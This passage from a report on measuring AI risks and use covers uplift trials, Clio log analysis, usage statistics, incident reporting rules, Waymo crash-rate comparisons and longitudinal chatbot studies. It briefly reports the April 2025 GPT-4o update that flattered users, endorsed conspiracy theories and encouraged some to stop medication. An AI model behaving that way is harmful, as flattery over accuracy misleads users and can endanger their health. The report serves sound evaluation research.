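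Developers do need one if they have promised to add safeguards once a model passes a threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon turned such a threshold into a rule. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The rule counted uplift as material if AI raised a score by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones. Only the uplift for radiological plans met this standard. Amazon added safeguards, tested the model again and found that it no longer exceeded the threshold.

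Fixing the rule in advance stops a company from explaining away an awkward result. But this rule requires several conditions to be met at once and uses a stricter significance test because there are many scores. This makes false alarms rarer but missed dangers more common, a questionable choice when a missed danger could kill people. A developer could reverse the burden of proof and accept a model only if the top of the interval around its estimated uplift is below a set limit. Hong's pooled result would pass if the limit were a threefold increase but fail if it were a doubling, even though the trial found no significant effect.

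A single study can provide both detailed description and a decision rule. Rodriguez and colleagues could trace the failures in Hong's trial to bad advice only because the researchers had kept the conversations and notebooks. But a study of ten people, however carefully observed, can't show that a model is safe to release.

### Results that outsiders can't check

Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Companies often summarize other studies in a few lines. One interviewee complained that such summaries made it hard to tell whether participants had been given a day or a week.

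Brief findings are also easy to misread. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write workable laboratory instructions for recreating a virus. Its internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This second finding need not contradict Hong's result. Five of Hong's participants succeeded without AI, so success with AI is evidence of uplift only if it is compared with success without AI.

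*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard that would settle many such questions. It is mainly for benchmarks, but an appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Under the standard, a report should name the exact model version and the safeguards that were active, and state which results would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out. It should also disclose how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them. Developers can withhold sensitive details from the public if they show them to an independent body, whose statement then appears in the report. The standard covers only reporting, so a weak study could comply if its report fully described the weaknesses.

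### How quickly the findings age

Cybersecurity gives the clearest reason to be careful with old results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave 157 people three simulated attacks to complete, and half of the participants had access to chatbots from 2025. Most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder ones. Chatbot refusals also slowed people down, and half of those with AI met at least one.

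The research organization RAND published that trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which reports a retest of the same challenges with Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its supervisors gave it simple requests that required no security knowledge, and stepped in mainly when a process got stuck.

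The retest had no control group and no novice volunteers, and nobody defended the target systems. It still makes the earlier null result a poor guide to 2026. When an agent does nearly all the work, the user's skill matters much less, so testing the agent alone measures much of what a novice could do with it. Laboratory work has not reached that point, because a person still has to handle the cells.

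Righetti therefore proposes a large laboratory trial about every six months, with cheaper benchmarks for models released in between. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest building tests for later models from the points in a large trial where AI helped or misled people. Such tests would quickly show whether a new model gives better advice, but only another trial could show whether novices can follow it. Righetti's proposal also assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded a model and can run it themselves.

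## Learning how AI is used from logs and surveys

AI companies keep logs of what users type and what the model answers. Unlike uplift studies, these logs show which tasks people bring to AI outside experiments. But users write about illnesses, debts and confidential work, and there are far more conversations than any staff could read. Anthropic therefore built Clio, a system in which AI models read the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them.

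### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

The process, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*, goes roughly like this:

1. The company draws a random sample of conversations. For its main analysis, Anthropic took one million from individual users and left out business customers.
2. A language model summarizes each conversation by answering set questions, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to omit private details, so a letter to a named landlord in Leeds might become "help with a dispute over a rental deposit".
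3. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into groups by how close their numbers are.
4. The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of extracting private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum.
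5. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
6. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still contains private information. That includes anything that would identify a 15-person business or a village of 100, as well as a single person.

Clio then arranges the groups in levels from broad to specific, so an analyst can start with writing and narrow down to drafting a dark comedy. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

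Anthropic tested Clio's sorting on 19,476 model-generated conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy may be lower for real users, who write less tidily than a model, and for harder tasks than recognising a topic, such as recognising that someone is in distress. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private data. However, Tamkin and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, which is hard to give for written descriptions.

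Clio can reveal uses nobody thought to look for, which is its main advantage over a fixed list of questions. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. But the minimum group size, which protects privacy, can hide rare problems. Suppose the minimum is 50 and a problem occurs in one conversation in 10,000. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about ten cases, too few to form a group, while a sample of a million would contain about 100, enough to meet the minimum.

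OpenAI sorts messages into fixed categories and publishes only numbers, which allows it to use differential privacy (OpenAI, 2026). This means adding small random errors to the statistics so that nobody can trace them back to an individual. Although this research is automated, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI was paying contractors to read some real conversations.

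### What people do with Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic applies this kind of analysis in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The March 2026 edition drew on one million conversations from a single week in February, according to PPC Land. For the June edition, the latest, Anthropic (2026) began sampling conversations continuously, which is useful because no single week is typical. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

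The June edition also classifies what people take away from a conversation. Explanations were the most common result (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). How people work varies with the product. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Counting messages would therefore weight the chat 13 times as heavily as the session, though each produced one article.

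OpenAI's research in this area started with a 2025 paper by Chatterji and others, which covered 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts. OpenAI's summary of the results, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked for a piece of work such as a draft or a program in 40%, and did neither in 11%. About 30% of use was for work.

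OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release called Signals. The October 2026 version classifies one million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026, using the same instructions to the classifier as the 2025 paper. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 files. These are some of the largest changes, along with the category that now leads:

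| Share of requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Sent by adults aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |

The drop from 13.5% to 4.6% is in a share of a growing total, so it doesn't show that programmers have abandoned ChatGPT. If the total tripled over the period, 4.6% of the new total would be slightly more than 13.5% of the old one. Signals also leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a programmer who moved from ChatGPT to Codex would disappear from the figures even if they were using more AI than before. It also excludes business accounts, people who deleted their accounts, and people who refused to let OpenAI train on their conversations.

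The new figures also can't be compared directly with the old ones. The 2025 paper found that 52% of users with classifiable names had typically feminine ones in July 2025. Signals measures the share of requests rather than users, so its figure of 51.8% for September 2026 doesn't show whether the share of users changed.

The choice of categories can affect results more than the size of the sample. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, which 65,689 American adults agreed to share. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but the share was 22% when a classifier looked for health in every conversation and counted emotional support. Similarly, TechInformed reports that almost 17% of over 800,000 work-related messages to ChatGPT concerned tasks from someone else's occupation, such as a marketer writing code.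 OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* puts the figure at 43.5% because it excludes generic work such as writing emails. Both figures are correct, and together they imply that about 60% of the messages were generic.

### Measuring something rare

The Rutgers team also looked for signs of reliance on AI by studying how people respond to ChatGPT's answers about politics. Users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of these conversations and mentioned a source outside the chat in 0.36%. In 80% of disputes over an answer, users stated an opinion they already had instead of looking for evidence.

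These figures suggest that people rarely check what they read, but the logs cover only what happens in the chat. They don't show when someone looks up a claim in a newspaper, for example, so the true rate of checking is probably higher. In about 81% of political conversations, users didn't react to the answers, which could reflect either trust or a lack of interest.

Such low figures also depend heavily on the accuracy of the classifier. Suppose a company wants to know how many conversations show harmful dependence on its chatbot, and the true share is 0.2%. Its classifier catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

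| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No dependence | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,178 | 98,822 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags about 1.2% of conversations, almost six times the true share. Only 180 of the 1,178 flags (15%) are correct, because harmless conversations are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the real cases do.

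If the company knows both error rates, it can correct the total. The share flagged is the catch rate times the true share, plus the false-alarm rate times everything else. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

which here is (0.01178 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.002, or 0.2%.

However, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the corrected result. If the company assumed a rate of 1.1% when it was actually 1%, it would calculate a true share of 0.09%, less than half the right answer. If it assumed 0.9%, it would get 0.31%. To measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations.

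Checking a random sample of the flags takes much less work. If reviewers read 500 of them and found that 15% were correct, the company could estimate the true share at between about 0.16% and 0.24%, provided the 90% catch rate is accurate. Measuring the catch rate is harder, because the missed cases are scattered among almost 99,000 other conversations. Checking flags also requires someone to read conversations about users' most private troubles, which Clio is designed to avoid. A company could use conversations that people have agreed to share, as the Rutgers panel did, though people who agree may differ from those who don't.

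A company that only wants to follow a trend still needs to correct the figures. If dependence doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, the share flagged would rise only from 1.18% to 1.36%, which a manager might easily dismiss.

### Asking people and businesses

Surveys can reach people who don't appear in an AI company's logs, including those who don't use AI. Official statistics agencies, such as the US Census Bureau and the EU's Eurostat, ask samples of businesses whether they use it. These surveys are the best source on how widely businesses have adopted AI, but the result depends on whether the agency counts firms or the people they employ. Suppose a town has 90 firms of 10 people and 10 firms of 500. If all the large firms and nine of the small ones use AI, 19% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 86% of the workers. Neither figure shows how many workers use AI, since a firm may answer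 yes when only one employee does.

Anthropic combined a survey with logs by linking the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions from May and June 2026. The respondents were far from typical workers, as about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. About 86% reported working faster and 68% reported learning more. People who handed whole tasks to Claude reported learning as much as everyone else, but Anthropic acknowledges that people may lose skills while believing they are learning.

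The same doubt applies to reported productivity gains. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median estimates were that AI made respondents three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard may save a lot of time on something the project hardly needed.

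There are good reasons to think that even the lower figures are too high:

- In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.
- Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many of the other respondents came from its own staff and their contacts. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer.
- METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.
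- Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

METR removed only 10 of 359 responses for poor quality. Most people's answers were reasonably consistent with one another, though consistent answers can still be wrong. METR still considers a doubling of value plausible, and it finds surveys useful because they are cheap and cover many kinds of work. It recommends also asking managers, who may judge the gains more accurately. When METR asked how much of their salary people would give up to keep AI for a month, the median answer was 29%. METR considers this weak evidence and suggests making the choice real next time by taking AI away from some respondents.

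### Heavy use without a visible speed-up

Each company's logs cover only its own customers. If someone writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT for recipes, neither Anthropic's logs nor OpenAI's show both uses. Outside researchers can rarely combine the two, and each company decides what to publish. However, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups designed studies that Anthropic ran for them.

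Logs also rarely show what came of a conversation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis was the most common use across 207,049 research sessions, at 33.7%, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed considered developing ideas and gathering data more important to their results.

Some usage reports measure success, but for the January edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) did so by asking Claude to judge the transcripts. A model can judge whether an answer looks complete, but not whether the user's spreadsheet later turned out to be wrong. The March edition found that people who had used Claude for at least six months scored higher on a measure of success than newer users, even on similar tasks. They may have learned to use it well, but if people who got poor results tended to give up in the first few months,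 the remaining users would have a higher success rate even without learning anything.

Heavy use of AI can fail to speed up work, as Google DeepMind's measurements of its own work show. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI was writing most of the company's production code in October 2026, but the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

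A month later, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build its successors. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, but this one is compatible with the index's steady trend. Suppose the index rose by 10 points, as it had the year before, but would have risen by only 8 without AI because the easier improvements had run out. AI would then account for a fifth of the gain, though the trend would look unchanged. The steady trend is also compatible with AI having contributed nothing, because nobody observed the lab working without it.

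Anthropic reports a clearer gain among its own employees. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company also produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative. Following the same people rules out the possibility that the keenest users were more productive to begin with, but other changes over the same months could still explain the gains. For example, growing demand for Claude would make sales easier with or without AI. The amount of code is also a doubtful measure of progress, as METR's first trial showed.

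Wilmers and colleagues suggest that large amounts of AI output may bring little extra progress because people have limited time to review it. By August, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as its employees. Non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. DeepMind may face a similar limit, since people there still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

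## Collecting incident reports and turning them into rates

Incident reports can capture harm that happens after a conversation ends, which logs and surveys rarely do. A single report may reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for. But a count of reports can mislead unless it is compared with the amount of use.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 16 crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis in 2023 that were serious enough to report to the police, and 47 in 2024. But the taxis drove more than four times as far in 2024, so crashes per million miles fell from 1.75 to 1.18. With so few crashes, chance could explain the fall, but the rates don't suggest that the taxis became more dangerous.

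### From an event to a published record

Those counts come from crash reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, has required from companies running automated vehicles since 2021. The scheme illustrates what each step of incident reporting involves:

1. Define an incident. NHTSA at first included any physical contact, so a car that scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot counted. It raised the threshold in June 2025, and any fall in reports since then may partly reflect the new rule.
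2. Decide who must report. NHTSA put the duty on companies. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, advise settling first whether the goal is learning or accountability, because that shapes what happens after a report.
3. Verify the reports. Companies write their own, and NHTSA took action against the operator Cruise for not fully reporting a crash involving a pedestrian.
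4. Remove duplicates. General Motors, which owned Cruise, filed a second report on every Cruise crash. Teoh and colleagues cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
5. Classify the incidents. For driverless trips, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered "remote". Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that searching the 2021–2024 reports for "none" alone returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other.
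6. Investigate the important ones. A form rarely explains why a crash happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating one in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone.
7. Publish the results. Waymo lists the report number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can check its classifications.

### News databases and legal duties

For most other kinds of AI, the best-known public collections draw mainly on the news. The AI Incident Database publishes incidents that people submit. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, gathers headlines from around the world. Both cover any AI system, and an entry may concern how people used a system rather than a fault in it. For example, one entry records that police in New Orleans used banned facial-recognition software. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for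 Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out that adding up such entries gives only the approximate frequency of news events. A rising total could mean more harm, more use of AI or more journalists covering it.

Legal reporting duties can reveal incidents that never reach the news. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to monitor them after release (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73). The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026), so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before the end of 2027. Other rules cover developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models.

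| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | High-risk duties postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most advanced models that have signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, but the reporting duty behind it has applied since August 2025 |
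| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Definitions of a reportable incident differ as much as the deadlines. California's includes loss of control over a model, or theft of one, that results in injury. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that persuaded one user to stop taking their medication.

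Outsiders can't yet learn much from these laws. California keeps the reports confidential and does not have to publish its first annual summary until January 2027. None of these reporting duties requires a company to publish how much people used its system, so even full compliance would produce incident counts rather than rates.

### What a count mixes together

The number of reports depends on three quantities:

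reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

In this invented example, two chatbots differ in all three:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 1 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 50 |
| Total harms | 100 | 50 |
| Share of harms reported | 40% | 10% |
| Reports | 40 | 5 |
| Reports per million conversations | 4 | 5 |

Chatbot B is five times as dangerous per conversation as chatbot A, yet A has eight times as many reports. Dividing reports by the number of conversations corrects for A's heavier use and puts the two in the right order, but they still look almost equally safe because the rate doesn't correct for differences in reporting. A's users report harms four times as readily, perhaps because a newspaper story taught them what to look for.

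Driving incidents can be counted per mile, but chatbots have no equally natural unit. If a user becomes delusional over weeks of conversations, the harm can't be assigned to a single conversation, so harms per user would be more informative than harms per conversation.

### Setting crashes against miles

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains that US companies must report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles they drive. IIHS is a research body funded by insurers, and it carried out the study by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other operators release little or none, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

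The crashes also have to be comparable. People leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, while companies have reported even scratches. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They excluded incidents that were not real crashes, happened off public roads, or happened while a person was driving. Of the remaining 736, they judged that 159 were or might be reportable, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver.

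Those cars drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, so their 64 crashes work out to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles. The table shows this comparison and some narrower ones, all excluding interstates and freeways.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
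| All police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The human figures are based on about 900,000 crashes, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes. If there are n Waymo crashes, dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96/√n) gives a good approximation to the 95% interval. This factor is about 1.3 for 64 crashes and about 4 for the two crashes in which a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead. The cyclist figure is based on three crashes, too few to show whether Waymo does better or worse than human drivers.

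Results for a single city can be just as uncertain. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes. One more crash would have put it 55% above, and one fewer would have put it 48% below.

Nobody died in a reported crash of an automated vehicle during the study period. But human drivers would average only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, and would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

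More recent figures come from Waymo itself, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Waymo's rate implies about 182 injury crashes over that mileage, and the same approximation gives an interval of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction. Waymo still considers its mileage too low for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

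The benefit varies greatly by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covers the first 56.7 million miles, found 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (interval 87% to 99%). In the latest figures, rear-end injury crashes are down 48%.

### Which human drivers?

The human crash rate can differ several-fold depending on the comparison chosen. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Teoh and colleagues use a wide area that includes Oakland. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes, and adds an estimate of unreported crashes.

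Weighting by location makes sense, because a taxi that works downtown should be compared with people driving downtown. The correction for unreported crashes is less certain, since it applies a national estimate of 32% to every city. Without it, Waymo's overall rate for human drivers would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's rate is lower with or without either adjustment, but the narrow statistical interval doesn't make the 82% figure exact.

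Both comparisons use the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk or distracted. That is the right average for estimating what happens if driverless taxis replace ordinary driving. The comparisons don't show whether the taxis are as safe as a sober, attentive driver, and nobody has the mileage figures to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

Injury figures are also hard to compare because empty cars have no occupants to injure. About half of Waymo's police-reportable driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of driverless vehicles' more serious crashes injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. When the driverless vehicle had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo responds that crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82%, and that its own airbags go off whether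 or not anyone is inside. This is good reason to believe that most of the improvement comes from the driving.

### How much depends on the company

Waymo supplies the mileage and writes the crash descriptions, and in its own analysis it also chooses the human comparison. The descriptions are a particular concern. Jang had a language model read crash descriptions from all the operators and decide which vehicle had hit the other. Separate data on the point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only 7 of them.

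Teoh and colleagues also relied on these descriptions, so they may have classed some serious crashes as minor. But Waymo had 64 reportable crashes, and at the human rate it would have had about 203. To account for the whole difference, the researchers would have had to misjudge 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they considered too minor, or 45%. Alternatively, Waymo would have had to report about three times as many miles as it drove. Errors that large are unlikely, though smaller ones could have exaggerated the difference.

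The IIHS study is a useful check because it used a different comparison with human drivers and a separate reading of the reports. It isn't fully independent, since it relied on Waymo's mileage figures and two of its authors had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

Some comparisons don't need mileage. Jang counted how often automated vehicles hit the vehicle ahead and how often another vehicle hit them from behind, using the second number as a rough measure of how much they drove. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle ahead 0.12 times for every time they were hit from behind (interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio was 1. This method includes companies that publish no mileage, but it would make a vehicle that often brakes suddenly and gets hit as a result look safer than it is. It also can't show whether automated vehicles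 crash more or less often overall.

### When compliance data become a league table

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* against treating data collected for regulators as if they were designed to compare systems. Their clearest example is California's record of disengagements, which are occasions when a test vehicle stopped driving itself. A company with better software may still record more disengagements if it tests on harder streets. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not comparisons between companies.

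Lin and colleagues describe four ways a comparison can go wrong. The recorded event may not represent safety, the amount of use may be unknown, the systems may operate in different conditions, or the companies may record events differently. They propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the claim and of the outcome, denominator, conditions and data that would support it. Evaluators would write it before looking at the available data.

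That is sound advice, and it rules out ranking companies by their raw crash counts. But Lin and colleagues did not test the contract, and driving is their only detailed case. Some mismatch is unavoidable, and the contract has no rule for how much is acceptable. Researchers could decide by calculating how wrong an assumption would have to be to reverse the result, as with the 139 misjudged crashes. The IIHS study shows that regulatory data can support a comparison if researchers clean the data and can get the mileage.

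### Inviting reports from the public

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained online that it was flattering them. Some posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues argue that social media exposed the problem partly because it affected many users and made entertaining posts. A problem that affected few people and was dull to read about could easily have gone unnoticed.

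Dai and colleagues propose a permanent channel called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator looks for patterns, and certain patterns trigger action. For example, a hospital could collect doctors' complaints about an AI note-taking tool, discover that it makes mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule, and warn its staff and the supplier. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

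One possible pattern is that a group of people files more than its share of reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out what this can show. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans, 20% of applicants are under 30, and that group files 35 of the first 100 reports of unfair refusals. The group's share of reports is 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75 times its share of applicants. Younger people may also be readier to complain. If they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per unfair refusal as applicants in general, then

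risk for the group ÷ average risk ≥ 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4

If they file 1.75 times as many, their risk may be no higher than average. The administrator can't tell which is true from the reports alone, and needs other evidence about who complains.

The estimate of 1.4 could also be partly due to chance. With 35 reports out of 100, the group's long-run share could plausibly be as low as 26%, or 1.3 times its share of applicants. Dividing that by 1.25 gives a risk only 1.04 times the average, so the bank would need more reports to be confident in the estimate.

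An administrator who checks after every report also has many chances to be misled by random variation. One of the tests that Dai and colleagues propose accounts for this by imagining a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets that the group's true share of reports is above 35%. In a simple version, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.65, and any other report multiplies it by 0.65. If the true share is exactly 35%, the bet is fair, because 0.35 × 1.65 + 0.65 × 0.65 = 1. Repeated fair bets have at most a one-in-ten chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 10, so raising an alarm at 10 dollars limits the risk of a false alarm to 10%, however often the administrator checks. With 29 groups to watch, the threshold rises to 290 dollars to keep the overall risk within the same limit.

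Dai and colleagues tried their tests on US reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the test version and threshold. The reports reached those counts between late February and late April 2021, before studies confirmed the pattern. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, which doctors' reports of individual cases had brought to light at the time.

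Free-text reports are better for discovering a harm that nobody has named, because people can describe problems that no form lists, but they are a poor guide to how common the harm is. The bank's 100 reports could come from 100 unfair refusals, or from 5,000 if only 2% led to a report, and the younger group's share could be 35% either way. To estimate the number of unfair refusals, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody complained about.

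## Following the same people over months

Some harms never produce an incident anyone could report. A doctor who relies on software to spot bowel growths may slowly get worse at spotting them unaided, and someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may see a little less of their friends each month. Detecting such changes requires a longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly.

Dependence, loss of skill and changed habits take time to appear. People also need time to learn to use a system well, so a trial in the first week can understate the benefit. Schwartz and colleagues note that the psychological harms linked to over-reliance on chatbots build up over many interactions, so a test that grades answers one at a time will miss them.

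### Length, spacing and taking the AI away

How long a study should run depends on how fast the outcome can plausibly change. Mood shifts within minutes, loneliness over weeks or months, and professional skill perhaps over years. Outcomes that change faster need more frequent measurement, though frequent questionnaires tire people and may make them drop out. Two rounds of measurement can reveal a change, but researchers usually need at least three to see which of two things changed first.

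Randomly assigning how people use AI gives the best evidence of its effects. But few people would let a researcher decide how they use chatbots for a year, so such trials tend to be short. The six-week trial of a wellbeing app at US universities in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) is long by the field's standards. Researchers can observe how people choose to use AI for much longer, but selection effects then make it harder to establish cause.

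To measure skill, researchers have to take the AI away, because results with AI don't show what people can still do alone. Ideally they test people immediately and again some weeks later, to see whether any loss of skill lasts.

### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

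People who used ChatGPT more finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The differences were small: each standard deviation of extra daily use was associated with about 0.03 points more loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 points more dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, so the finding doesn't show that it made anyone lonely. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for starting scores wouldn't correct for that.

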